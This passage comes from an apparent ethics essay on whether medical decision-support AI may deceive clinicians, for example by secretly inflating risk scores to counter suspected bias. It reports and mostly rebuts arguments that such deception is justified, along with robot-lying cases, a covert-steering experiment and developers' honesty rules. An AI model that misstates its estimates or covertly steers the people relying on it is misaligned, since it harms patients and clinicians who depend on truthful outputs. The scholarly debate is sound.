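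A simplified calculation shows how this works. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, advice can help only when it contradicts the expert, and then exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance that the AI is right when they disagree, and a the chance that the expert accepts its advice. The expected gain in correct diagnoses is

a × p − a × (1 − p) = a(2p − 1)

Suppose a cardiologist diagnoses men well but often misses heart disease in women. When he and the AI disagree about a woman, the AI is right 80% of the time and he is right the other 20%. He accepts its advice half of the time, so advising him adds an expected 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 correct diagnoses per disagreement. When they disagree about a man, the AI is right only 45% of the time, so its advice would do more harm than good. If interrupting him is as bad as losing 0.05 correct diagnoses, the AI advises him about women and stays silent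 about men.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on real data with simulated expert behaviour. They report that it added significantly more value than other advisors and, where it could not help, avoided making results worse than the expert's own. Unlike the researchers who inflated an AI's confidence in experiments, they want advice to persuade through confidence that is stated truthfully. TeamRules would still need testing with practising clinicians.

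A weakness of TeamRules is that the more often a clinician rejects good advice about a group of patients, the less of it he gets. If the cardiologist accepts advice about women only 5% of the time, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which is too small to justify interrupting him, so the system stops advising him about women. A hospital should therefore set a level of risk above which the system always gives advice, or send those cases to a second reader.

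Whether selective silence is honest depends on how the clinician interprets it. If he knows that the system gives advice only when this is likely to improve on his decision, he can infer from silence that advice probably wouldn't have helped. But if he takes silence to mean that the AI agrees with him, he may become more confident for no good reason, and a developer who knows this and doesn't correct it is sustaining a false belief. Withholding only reassuring scores to keep him worried would be worse, and is deceptive in the same way as a slanted summary. The simplest safeguard is to explain the rule to the clinician and let him see the system's real estimate whenever he asks.

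### Showing the adjustment

A developer can also make the correction but disclose it. The screen might show an estimated risk of 34% and, next to it, a score of 50% labelled "adjusted for your past decisions". The clinician from the earlier example estimates 18% himself and gives the score half the weight. If he accepts a share k of the 16-point correction, his final estimate is

0.5 × (34 + 16k) + 0.5 × 18 = 26 + 8k

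The clinician treats at 30%, so he has to accept at least half of the correction to reach that threshold. He takes all of a secret correction as long as he believes the score, but a disclosed one has less effect the more he disagrees with it.

That loss is partly a benefit, because an unbiased clinician can reject a correction he does not need. But we can't assume that the clinicians who reject it will be the unbiased ones. A clinician with an unconscious bias may be sure he has none. A visible correction could also make him trust the whole system less, as happened when Li and colleagues disclosed an AI's overconfidence. If he rejects the correction and his reliance weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, his final estimate is about 24%, which is worse than the 26% he would have reached with an ordinary honest score.

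Another problem with the adjusted score is that 50% is nobody's estimate of this patient's risk. A nurse might read it as one, or the clinician might repeat it to the patient. The screen could instead show 34% with a note that the clinician has tended to treat similar patients as if their risk were 8 points lower. That gives him the same information without putting a misleading number in the record.

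### Agreeing to be deceived

In authorised deception, people agree in advance to be deceived, without knowing when or how. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed it for research because some experiments, such as those on placebos, may fail if participants know exactly what the researchers are testing. Wendler and Miller suggest telling people before they enrol that the study involves deception, so that they can refuse, and explaining the details afterwards. A hospital could similarly tell its clinicians that some of the system's outputs will differ from its real estimates.

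Airports have used a version of this for years. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners know that this happens but not when. After responding or failing to respond, the screener sees a message saying that the threat was fictitious. The practice keeps screeners alert to things they almost never see and lets the airport measure how many threats they miss.

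The effect of authorised deception on a clinician depends on how well he can guess which scores are false. Suppose he thinks that one score in ten is 16 points too high. If he can't tell which ones, he subtracts 1.6 points from every score, and the deception corrects his bias almost as well as it would if it were secret. If he can tell, he subtracts the full 16 points from each false score, and the deception has no effect. The table compares the options for two patients. One has a true risk of 34% and sees the biased clinician. The other has a true risk of 24% and sees an unbiased clinician whom the developer has wrongly classified as biased, so this clinician's final estimate should stay below 30%.

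| What the clinician sees or knows | Biased clinician, true risk 34% | Unbiased clinician, true risk 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 26%, no treatment | 24%, no treatment |
| Secret correction | 34%, treats | 32%, treats wrongly |
| Disclosed correction, accepts all of it | 34%, treats | 32%, treats wrongly |
| Disclosed correction, accepts half | 30%, treats | 28%, no treatment |
| Disclosed correction, rejects it | 26%, no treatment | 24%, no treatment |
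| Authorised deception, suspects one score in ten | 33%, treats | 31%, treats wrongly |
| Authorised deception, guesses correctly | 26%, no treatment | 24%, no treatment |

A clinician can guess which scores have been altered much more easily than a screener can guess which threats are fictitious. Fictitious threats are rare and can appear in any bag, but compensation raises the scores of nearly all the patients in one group. A clinician who knows that the hospital alters scores to offset racial bias can work out which patients' scores it has raised. The hospital could keep the announcement vague, but then he would not know much about what he was agreeing to. It could also alter other patients' scores at random so that he could not tell which ones were compensated, but this would put those other patients at risk for no benefit to them. And if clinicians are free to refuse, the most biased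 may be the ones who refuse.

The airport method also reveals each deception within moments, before anyone acts on it, whereas a false severity score helps only if the clinician believes it until he has decided on treatment. A hospital could copy the method more closely by adding fictitious patients to a clinician's list of cases. Their records would be identical except that some patients would be Black and others white, and the software would tell him that a patient was fictitious as soon as he had made his decision. He would get immediate feedback on his judgement, and the hospital would learn whether he treats the two groups differently, without the differences in case mix that confound comparisons of real patients. Every real patient's score would be true, though the exercise would take some of the clinician's time and the hospital would have to stop fictitious orders from reaching the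 pharmacy.

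## Can a good motive override the duty to be truthful?

Honest methods will fail with some clinicians, and a developer may then conclude that only a false score will get certain patients treated. Swaminathan and Danks argue that the developer may show the false score, because honesty is a prima facie duty that a more substantial moral consideration, such as the patient's need for care, can override. They add that "it becomes ethical when the deception is judged with respect to its underlying motive". They cite Isaac and Bridewell's *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), a book chapter on why robots might need to deceive, for this claim.

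Most philosophers accept that a weightier duty can override honesty. Swaminathan and Danks answer the objection from truthfulness by saying that the patient gets the required care and would presumably consent. But the developer lies to the clinician, and the patient can't release the developer from a duty owed to the clinician. The patient's need therefore has to outweigh that duty, so the argument depends on how weighty the duty is.

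### What Isaac and Bridewell argue

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell assume that ordinary conversation follows standing norms, such as being truthful, relevant and polite. They say a speaker has an ulterior motive when he ranks another goal above those norms, even if that goal is neither secret nor wicked. *Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, gives the example of a used-car salesman who says a car's wheels are in great condition. He is lying if he thinks they are bad, and "bullshitting" if he has no idea. If the wheels are fine and he mentions them to distract the buyer from the car's faults, he is paltering, which means deceiving with a truth.

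The same categories apply to the outputs described earlier. A developer whose system shows 50% when its estimate is 34% is lying. If he shows an accurate red banner that he expects the clinician to misread, he is paltering. If he chooses an explanation because it persuades this clinician, regardless of what produced the score, he is close to bullshitting.

In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, Isaac and Bridewell (2014) classify deception but leave its moral status aside. One of their examples is a patient with a severe headache who asks an emergency physician for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, and may want it for recreational use. They claim that their framework has features "both necessary and sufficient" for detecting deception. Swaminathan and Danks use the same phrase to make a different claim, about when deception is permissible.

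In their 2017 chapter, Isaac and Bridewell argue that ethical evaluation should target the ulterior motive, "not the veridicality of speech per se". Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, takes them to hold that robotic deception is acceptable whenever it serves a greater good. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe the position in much the same way.

But we can agree to evaluate the motive without knowing which motives are good enough to justify deception. To conclude that the deception is permissible, we must also accept that helping this patient outweighs being honest with this clinician. Swaminathan and Danks had assumed this before they cited the chapter, so the chapter does not independently support it.

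The two researchers think some deception is good. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac mentions complimenting a colleague's haircut and showing interest in the sports team the colleague supports. Bridewell's "Scotty Principle", named after a *Star Trek* character, is closer to compensation. Someone triples his estimate of how long a complex task will take, which makes him look efficient and protects his supervisor from unexpected delays.

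The tripled estimate, like an inflated risk score, misstates a number that somebody else will act on. It does little harm if the supervisor only has to wait. But if he has to choose between a two-hour repair and a four-hour replacement, and hears that the repair takes six hours, he chooses the replacement and loses two hours. A clinician uses a severity score to make this kind of choice.

### Motive, intention and outcome

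A developer's motive is the reason he acts, such as concern for undertreated patients. His intention is what he plans to bring about, including the means, so he intends the clinician to believe that the system's risk estimate is 50%. The outcome is what happens to the patient.

Suppose one developer adds 16 points to the scores out of concern for patients, and another adds the same 16 points because more treatment earns his customers more revenue. The code, the clinicians' beliefs and the patients' results are the same in both cases. If motive decided whether the deception was permissible, a hospital would have to keep the first system and switch off the second, although nobody on the ward could tell them apart.

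John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment, and that the motive affects only what we think of the rescuer. W. D. Ross, who introduced prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930), rejected utilitarianism but agreed with Mill about motives. He held that duty requires certain acts but not certain motives, partly because we can't choose our motives at will. Swaminathan and Danks therefore combine Ross's idea of an overridable duty with a claim about motives that Ross denied.

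A good motive can still excuse someone. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, while an excuse reduces the blame for an act that was wrong. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial has an excuse. A developer who carefully but mistakenly judged that a clinician was biased might have one too. We would blame him less than the developer who wanted revenue, but the hospital would still have to remove his correction.

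A bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, as when an employer turns down an applicant because of her race. The argument for deceiving clinicians to counteract their biases needs the reverse, a good motive that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Doctors once relied on that idea when they deceived patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote the Hippocratic *Decorum*, which advised physicians to conceal most things from patients because many had become worse after learning about their condition. The motive was kind, but support for withholding bad news has since fallen significantly among doctors and patients.

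The five conditions concern evidence, consent, success and harm, so someone assessing a proposal can drop the claim about motives and still apply all five. But a developer's motive is evidence about what they will do next. A developer who cares about patients is more likely to stop a correction that isn't working than one who earns money from each treatment.

### The murderer at the door

In the Gizmodo interview, Isaac describes a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. If the robot can't lie, it can only stay silent, which may not help the victim much. A lie might send the murderer the wrong way.

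Immanuel Kant considered the human version of this case, in which a murderer asks a householder where his friend is, in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797). He concluded that the householder may not lie even to save his friend. He argued that we owe everyone the truth in statements we cannot avoid making, because lies weaken the general trust on which contracts and rights depend. He also thought that a liar is answerable for whatever follows from the lie. If the householder says that his friend has gone out, and the friend has in fact slipped out and the murderer finds and kills him in the street, the householder shares responsibility for the death.

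Few people accept Kant's conclusion about the murderer, but his reasons apply better to the developer. The householder has to answer the man on his doorstep, whereas a developer can build a system that shows no score. The developer's deception can also do more harm than misleading one caller, because risk scores are useful only if clinicians can generally trust them. The point about responsibility also has some force. If the developer raises 34% to 50% and the patient dies from an unnecessary drug, the developer can't simply blame the model's uncertainty, because he replaced its estimate with a number based on his own opinion of the clinician.

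Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's principles are less strict than his essay suggests. One of Kant's tests is whether a plan would still work if everyone in the same position followed it. Lying to murderers passes this test. A murderer who asks where his victim is assumes the householder does not know his purpose, so he will believe the answer even if everyone lies to known murderers.

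Kant's second test forbids treating people merely as means. It rules out almost all lies, since people can't agree to a lie while it is deceiving them. Korsgaard treats this test as an ideal for ordinary life. She thinks we may depart from it when following it would make us tools of evil, but even then we must pass the first test.

A clinician with an unconscious bias thinks he is fair, so he might believe his own scores even if he knew that developers lie to biased clinicians. The lie could therefore pass the first test. But the developer lacks the householder's reason for departing from the ideal. A murderer uses the truth to find his victim, so an honest householder helps him kill. An accurate score of 34% helps the patient if the clinician heeds it, and the harm comes from his discounting it, so showing him the score does not make the developer a tool of his bias.

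The clinician also hasn't concealed his purpose, and he has asked for the truth in a professional setting. The surgeon who exaggerates illness because he wants interesting operations is closer to the murderer, since he may be using the system to pursue a hidden goal. But his hospital can question or suspend him, which a householder can't do to a murderer.

The murderer example also assumes that the householder knows who is at the door. Suppose instead that 36% of the callers are harmless, the same as the share of flagged clinicians who were unbiased in an earlier example. Lying to every caller would send the harmless ones on a wasted walk, just as a developer who lies to every flagged clinician exposes some of their patients to unnecessary treatment.

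### How much a lie has to gain

Ross's theory leaves more room for a lie than Kant's. He thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to speak truthfully, and he gave no fixed ranking of this duty against others. But he thought we should keep a promise even if keeping it produced 1,000 units of good and breaking it produced 1,001. He also thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise owes the other person amends. On this view, a developer might be allowed to lie to save a patient in grave danger, but not to raise treatment rates a little, and would owe the clinician amends for the lie.

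An act consequentialist believes that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so a lie is bad only because of its effects. Suppose that a false score gains one unit of benefit if the clinician is biased and loses one if he is not, and that 64% of the clinicians who see false scores are biased. The expected gain for each affected patient is

0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 units

If each false score has a 1% chance of exposing the practice, and exposure does more than 28 units of harm through lost trust, honesty has the better expected result. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, exposure would have to do more than 2,800 units of harm. An act consequentialist could therefore support compensation, but the developer would have to show that exposure was unlikely enough or its harm small enough.

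Rule consequentialists judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. If everyone accepted a rule allowing developers to inflate scores for biased clinicians, clinicians would know about it and discount their scores, which would remove much of the benefit. Brad Hooker's version, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), includes a rule to prevent disasters even if this means breaking other rules. That rule might permit a single lie to save a dying patient, but it would be hard to use it to justify a permanent adjustment of one group's scores.

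In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok starts with a presumption against lying, so the liar must justify the lie. She first asks whether there is a truthful alternative. A developer would fail this test if the hospital had never tried feedback, checklists or a second reader.

Bok also warns that liars tend to overrate their good intentions and their chances of escaping discovery, and to underrate the harm to the people they deceive and to trust in general. This is one reason she wants them to justify their lies to a reasonable public. Her warning is a problem for compensation, because the developer would be correcting the clinician's bias with a judgement that is also prone to bias.

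### What the clinician takes a score to mean

Seana Shiffrin argues in *Speech Matters* (2014) that lying can be wrong even when it fools nobody. We can't observe each other's thoughts, she argues, so we depend on sincere statements to learn them. A liar presents something as his belief when it is not, and so damages our main way of knowing each other's minds. Shiffrin makes exceptions for settings where listeners have no reason to expect sincerity, such as a play. She also allows lying to a would-be murderer about facts that would help him kill, because he has no claim to sincere help with that, but she does not allow lying to him about everything.

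A decision-support system may have no beliefs, but a clinician still relies on its output to learn what it calculated. Airport screeners know that some of the weapons on their screens aren't real, so their situation resembles Shiffrin's exceptions. A clinician reading a severity score hasn't been warned that it might be false, and he isn't asking for help with wrongdoing.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* proposes a similar test for AI systems that negotiate with people. Whether such a system may lie depends on whether the situation contains an "invitation of trust", which can vary between cultures. In some negotiations, both sides may expect bluffing, but a hospital that asks clinicians to consult a risk score has invited their trust.

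### Doctors who deceive insurers

The closest human precedent is a doctor who gives an insurer false information because it will not otherwise pay for a treatment that a patient needs. American Medical News reports that experts have described this practice as "uncommon but far from rare". About a quarter of the public approves of misrepresenting facts to an insurer in certain circumstances. The American Medical Association opposes such deception whatever the doctor's intent. According to Advisory Board's *Should doctors lie to insurers on behalf of patients* (2013), ethicists say that doctors should not lie to patients but disagree about lying to a third party for a patient's sake.

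Tavaglione and Hurst (2012), in *Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients*, argue that physicians are sometimes justified in lying for their patients and may even have a duty to do so. In an earlier paper with the same title, Nicolas Tavaglione reasons that medicine, as a practice, has its own central purpose of helping patients who face disease or injury. Its most important rule, on this view, is therefore to act for the patient's benefit, and if payment rules deny a patient a needed treatment, a conscientious physician must find a way around them.

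Tavaglione and Hurst reply that critics who appeal to honesty and justice commit an "idealistic fallacy", the mistake of judging people in an unjust world by standards meant for a just one. They say that telling the truth would be "honoring an ideal principle in a nonideal world" (quoted in Ethical Psychology, 2013, a repost of a *New York Times* column on the debate).

Tavaglione describes four ways a physician can get around the rules: choosing the most favourable of several correct descriptions, exaggerating the condition's severity, changing the diagnosis, or inventing symptoms. He considers only the last two clear lies, and says that the dishonesty of an exaggeration depends on its extent. A false risk score exaggerates severity, but with a precise figure that the developer knows is not the system's estimate. It is therefore a lie by Tavaglione's standard, which is conveying a belief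 one knows to be false.

Some critics reply that if too many doctors deceive insurers to help patients, insurers will tighten their spending further, much as clinicians would discount inflated scores. Medical Economics' *Managed care can lying be good medicine* warns that a false diagnosis in a patient's record could lead to a treatment error. In the same article, the medical ethicist Matthew Wynia says that a patient who knows his doctor lied for him may wonder whether the doctor will also lie to him. An industry spokesman points out that doctors can appeal against an insurer's decision.

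Tavaglione also reports two objections from the ethicist Haavi Morreim. The first is that patients who get more than their share through a lie do so at other patients' expense. The second is that lying can prolong bad policies because people lie instead of challenging them openly. This objection applies directly to compensating for a clinician's bias, because a hospital that does so quietly has less reason to address the bias.

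The idea of an idealistic fallacy is probably the best support Swaminathan and Danks could take from this debate. They could argue that a strict rule of honesty towards clinicians belongs in a world where clinicians treat everyone fairly. But we also need rules against lying in an unjust world, because they protect us from people who are mistakenly sure that their lies are justified, and an unjust world may well contain more such people.

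Even if the argument justifies deceiving insurers, it is hard to extend to deceiving clinicians. Tavaglione's physician has a duty to a particular patient, who is fully informed and has agreed to the treatment. Tavaglione also assumes that no skilled professional could deny that the patient needs it. A developer usually has no such relationship with the patient and works from a probability. The developer also overrides the treating clinician, whose judgement Tavaglione wanted to protect from outside interference.

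| | Murderer | Insurer | Biased clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he know about the problem? | Yes, he intends to kill | Yes, it applies its own rule | Often not |
| What does he use the truth for? | To find his victim | To decide whether to pay | To decide on treatment |
| Who judges what the other person needs? | The householder, and the need is obvious | The treating physician | The developer, who has usually not met the patient |
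| What could the liar do instead? | Refuse to answer | Appeal | Give feedback or bring in a second reader |
| Who suffers if the liar has misjudged the case? | A harmless caller | The insurer, and perhaps other patients | The patient |

### Is an AI advisor's duty stricter than a person's?

A doctor who lies to an insurer makes a decision about one patient, while a developer's policy can affect every clinician who uses the system. Suppose 10,000 clinicians use it, and a screen with the same error rates as before flags 1,250 of them, including 450 who are unbiased. If each sees 20 relevant patients a month, the system shows 9,000 false scores a month to unbiased clinicians and 16,000 to biased ones, so wider use increases both the benefits and the harms.

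Scale matters more for how mistakes and distrust spread. Thousands of doctors who lie to insurers will make different mistakes, and some will notice their own, but a faulty rule in the software will repeat the same error until somebody finds it. If the practice becomes public, the 8,750 clinicians who always saw true scores will also have reason to doubt their scores.

Users also cannot tell what the system's motives are. Bridewell and Isaac argue that a listener has to infer why someone has said something false before he can respond sensibly. A clinician can learn over several years whether a colleague exaggerates out of concern for patients. But an inflated score looks the same whether its developer wanted to help patients or sell a treatment. Danaher thinks that a robot's hidden goals will often be those of its designers or manufacturers.

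In the Gizmodo interview, Bridewell answers a similar worry by saying that nobody forces us to believe what we hear, because we can evaluate the source, context and content. That is true when a salesman makes a suspicious claim, but almost none of the physicians in the covert-steering experiment suspected manipulation, which makes the reply less reassuring.

Research on public opinion gives mixed support for a stricter standard for AI. Danaher cites two studies in which people judged robots more by consequences, and less by rules, than they judged humans. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. In the scenario, falsely telling a teammate that one area was already clear would send them elsewhere and help the team. Opinions split into two camps, and it made no significant difference whether a human or a robot told the lie.

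In a survey of 498 people reported in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), participants generally approved when a robot misrepresented something in the outside world. They approved least when it concealed one of its own abilities or internal states, which Danaher calls betrayal. A false severity score involves both kinds of deception, because it misrepresents the patient's illness and hides that the system has profiled the clinician. The finding is only suggestive, because each participant read one of three stories, one for each kind of deception, and the details of the stories may explain part of the difference.

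It may be more useful to compare a decision-support system with a hospital laboratory than with a colleague. Suppose a laboratory reported falsely high potassium results to doctors it considered careless. Most clinicians would think this much worse than a colleague exaggerating to get their attention, because they can question the colleague but have to rely on the laboratory's figures without checking them. The developer of a decision-support system has a stricter duty to be truthful than a colleague does because clinicians have to rely on the system in the same way, not because it is a machine.

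### The rules that AI developers set

Anthropic holds its Claude models to a higher standard of honesty than many people apply to themselves. In its January 2026 constitution for the models, it says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute rule, but describes it as close to one. Its reasons include the number of people Claude talks to, since a lie that seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

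OpenAI's rules are more flexible. Under the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, a model should be honest with the user by default. It should not make false statements or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Users can change this default, for example by asking the model to lie to them, but developers may not have the model deceive users in ways that harm their interests.

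Anthropic's rules don't allow a hospital to tell Claude to report 50% when its estimate is 34%, however good the hospital's motive. OpenAI's rules are less clear about a lie that benefits a third person. They probably exclude this lie too, though they would more easily allow authorised deception. The hospital might claim that the false score does the clinician no harm because it helps him treat his patients correctly, but he has an interest in knowing the real grounds for a decision he must answer for.

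Both documents cover a language model's statements. A hospital could get an honest estimate of 34% from the model and have a separate program display 50%. The clinician would then see a false score even though the model's estimate was honest.

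## What is owed to the clinician?

Swaminathan and Danks also have to answer the objection that deceiving a clinician fails to respect his autonomy. "Autonomy" here can mean personal autonomy, the right to run one's own life, which a doctor exercises when he refuses a drug for his own high blood pressure. It can also mean professional discretion, the authority to make decisions about other people. Hospitals and licensing boards give clinicians this discretion because a trained person who has examined the patient usually decides better than a fixed rule would.

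Personal autonomy includes a limited right to make bad choices, but a clinician's professional discretion does not, because it exists for the benefit of patients. Similarly, a football referee has wide discretion but no right to penalise one team more harshly than the other.

### Does a biased clinician have a right to his bias?

In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) deny that autonomy is good without qualification. They say it is bad to use one's autonomy to undermine other people's freedom, and cite Russian oligarchs who use their freedom partly to dominate others. They hold that a loss of freedom is prima facie bad, which means other values can outweigh it. If a clinician sends a seriously ill patient home because of her race, he may limit her life far more than correcting his judgement would limit his.

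A clinician's bias is a good reason for a hospital to restrict his discretion. The hospital could openly let the AI system grade severity, or require a second opinion whenever he decides against treatment. But a person can lack the right to make biased decisions and still have a right to the truth. An employer who lies to a cashier about his pay wrongs him, even though the cashier has no right to the money in the till.

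### Liability to be deceived

A bolder argument comes from the ethics of self-defence, where a person is liable to some treatment if he has forfeited his right against it through his own conduct, so that the defender does not wrong him. Cécile Fabre uses similar reasoning in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022) to argue that spies may deceive people to prevent serious violations of rights.

The argument, applied to the clinician, is that the patient has a right to the care her illness calls for and that he is about to violate it, whether he knows it or not. Someone about to violate another person's right loses his own right not to be subjected to whatever is necessary and proportionate to stop him. A false score stops the clinician and does him little harm, so the developer does not wrong him by showing it.

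If this argument works, a developer owes nothing for the deception to a clinician who is liable to be deceived. This is a stronger conclusion than the claim that the patient's need outweighs the duty to be truthful, because a developer who overrides that duty may still owe the clinician amends.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be liable to defensive force without being to blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that you may kill an innocent man who is falling towards you if he would otherwise crush you to death. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) that liability requires responsibility but not blame. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk of killing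 someone. Kimberly Ferzan argues in *Culpable Aggression* (2012) that only culpable people are liable.

A clinician with an unconscious bias resembles McMahan's driver, since he chose a profession in which he knows misjudgements harm patients. If nobody has shown him his figures, he may be liable on Thomson's and McMahan's views but not on Ferzan's. If he has seen the figures and dismissed them without further thought, he is at least partly to blame. A consciously prejudiced clinician is liable on all three views.

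An unbiased clinician is not liable to be deceived on any of these accounts, because he isn't about to violate anyone's rights. The first condition for permissible deception requires only a justified belief that the clinician is biased. That belief may excuse a developer who turns out to be wrong, but it can't take away an innocent clinician's right not to be deceived. The developer therefore wrongs every clinician whom the hospital has mistakenly flagged as biased.

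Liability also covers only what is necessary to prevent the harm, so a developer can't appeal to liability before trying to tell the clinician about his bias. A lie might be the only option left if a patient needs treatment within the hour, the clinician has already rejected an honest score of 34%, and no colleague is available. But the hospital can talk to him by the following week, so the same argument does not justify a correction that runs for months.

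The requirement of proportion is easier to meet, since a false belief about a number is a small harm compared with an untreated illness. But most of the false scores would not prevent a wrong decision. With honest scores, the clinician in the main example wrongly leaves patients untreated only when their risk is from 30% to just under 38%. If 100 patients from the group he underrates have true risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a system that raises every score misleads him about all 100 to change about 8 decisions.

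If the developer raised only those eight scores, a patient with a 34% risk would appear as 50%, while a sicker patient with a 40% risk would still appear as 40%. A clinician who used the scores to decide whom to see first would choose the wrong patient.

### The information he needs to think for himself

Suspending a clinician stops him from acting, whereas a false score works only if he keeps reasoning normally. The developer chooses the conclusion she wants him to reach and gives him a false number that will lead him to it.

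Rubel and colleagues argue that algorithmic systems can wrong people by withholding information they are owed. They distinguish practical agency, which involves making decisions, forming plans and carrying them out, from cognitive agency, which is the control we have over our beliefs and values when we evaluate them. A clinician needs the system's real estimate to exercise practical agency and the evidence of his own bias to exercise cognitive agency.

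The AI's real estimate matters because the clinician may use the score for more than one decision. Suppose the hospital's protocol calls for an additional scan at scores of 45% or above. The clinician reads 50% and orders the scan, although the true risk is 34%. The developer set the correction on the assumption that the clinician would give the score half the weight in his judgement, but the protocol uses the score alone.

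It may be worse that the clinician loses the evidence of his bias, because he cannot reconsider a habit he doesn't know he has. A shopkeeper who kept overcharging one group of customers by mistake would presumably want to know, even if the till could quietly correct his arithmetic.

A supporter of compensation can reply that the bias itself threatens the clinician's autonomy. Rubel and colleagues hold that autonomy requires competence, as well as beliefs and values that are authentically one's own. They describe a person who grew up in a closed religious community and absorbed standards that limit her without her noticing. An unconscious bias might be similar. If so, a false score would bring the clinician's decisions closer to values he really holds.

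This is a fair reply to the complaint that the deception frustrates his aims. But it does not give him back control of his beliefs, because he still underestimates how ill the patient is and does not know it. Telling him about the bias would serve the same values and let him act on them himself.

Rubel and colleagues add that freedom requires non-domination, which means not depending on someone else's goodwill. They argue that a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission is not free, even if he always gives it. A clinician's access to real scores would similarly depend on the developer's opinion of him. This is true even for an unbiased clinician who has only seen real scores, because the developer could start altering them without his knowledge.

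The comparison is imperfect, because a voter has a basic political right to vote, while a clinician has a delegated power that a hospital may properly control. But the hospital can do so through rules that the clinician knows about and can challenge, whereas he can't challenge a correction that is kept secret from him.

Deception would also distort the clinician's role as a check on the system. In *AI decision-support*, Luxton (2022) discusses a proposal in which the system gives a physician a second opinion, another physician gives a third if the first two disagree, and a person always makes the final decision. If the second opinion is an inflated score, some disagreements will exist only because the developer created them.

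### Is it betrayal?

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks, and hidden state deception conceals one that it has. He defines robots as having bodies, but the classification also works for systems without them, such as software that displays a risk score on a screen.

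A false severity score is what Danaher calls external state deception, meaning deception about something outside the machine itself. He gives the example of a diagnostic robot that misleads someone about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. He thinks such deception can do serious harm but raises no special problem, because the rules that apply to people also apply to robots. By that reasoning, the software may not exaggerate a patient's risk to the clinician if a colleague may not.

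The score also implies that the system estimated the risk at 50%, when it had calculated 34%. This looks like superficial state deception, which Danaher usually does not count as deception. He argues that a robot's outward behaviour is our best evidence of its internal states, so a signal is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other signals. Here, the displayed score conflicts with the 34% in the system's logs.

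Concealing that the system has profiled the clinician is hidden state deception. Danaher's definition requires a signal that conceals something, so silence about the profile might not qualify on its own. Here the signal is the score, which looks ordinary and so suggests that any clinician would see the same number for the same patient.

Danaher calls hidden state deception a betrayal only within what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls thick relations, such as those between friends or relatives, who share a history and a sense of belonging. In thin relations, such as market exchanges, he thinks duties come largely from contracts and user agreements, and other moral considerations easily override them. He suggests that self-driving cars and robot baristas may only ever have thin relations with people. The same is surely true of a risk score in a patient's record. Danaher would therefore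 probably call the hidden profile deceptive, but not a betrayal, and ask whether it served a greater good.

A conversational assistant could be different, because Danaher thinks shared experiences can make a relation thick. If a clinician had talked through difficult cases with the assistant every day for years, their relation might become thick, and secretly profiling the clinician would then be much harder to defend.

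Danaher also mentions fiduciary relationships, in which one party owes another a professional duty of loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. He suggests that such duties could bind robots or the people who make and control them. An AI advisor that owed this loyalty to the clinician would breach it by deceiving the clinician. If it owed the loyalty to the patient, Danaher's argument might even favour the deception, because he expects a loyal robot sometimes to deceive outsiders for the person it serves. An AI advisor in a hospital serves both the clinician and the patient, and Danaher accepts that duties to several users can conflict.

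An assessor should therefore read the hospital's agreement with its clinicians. If the hospital has promised in it that every score is the system's real estimate, secretly adjusting scores to offset a clinician's biases breaks that promise as well as the general duty not to deceive.

### Who answers for the decision?

A hospital might wrongly flag a clinician as biased. His patient's true risk is 24%, below the treatment threshold, but the screen shows 40%. If he treats her and the drug injures her, most of the moral blame belongs to the developer, because the clinician had good reason to rely on the score. But he still has to explain the decision to her family. Because he doesn't know the score was inflated, his explanation will be false, and he can't give the excuse that would clear him.

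Now suppose he trusts his own judgement and sends her home. The evidence supports this decision, although 24 in every 100 such patients will turn out to be ill. If she is one of them and sues, the record will show that he ignored a high-risk warning, but not that the warning differed from the system's real estimate. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently keep an AI's findings on patients' images.

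Research with mock jurors suggests that this could damage his defence. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a report for Axios, describes results that Michael Bernstein and colleagues had published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer. Each case had five versions, and the researchers assigned participants to one at random. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient or the patient's family, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

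| What the participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

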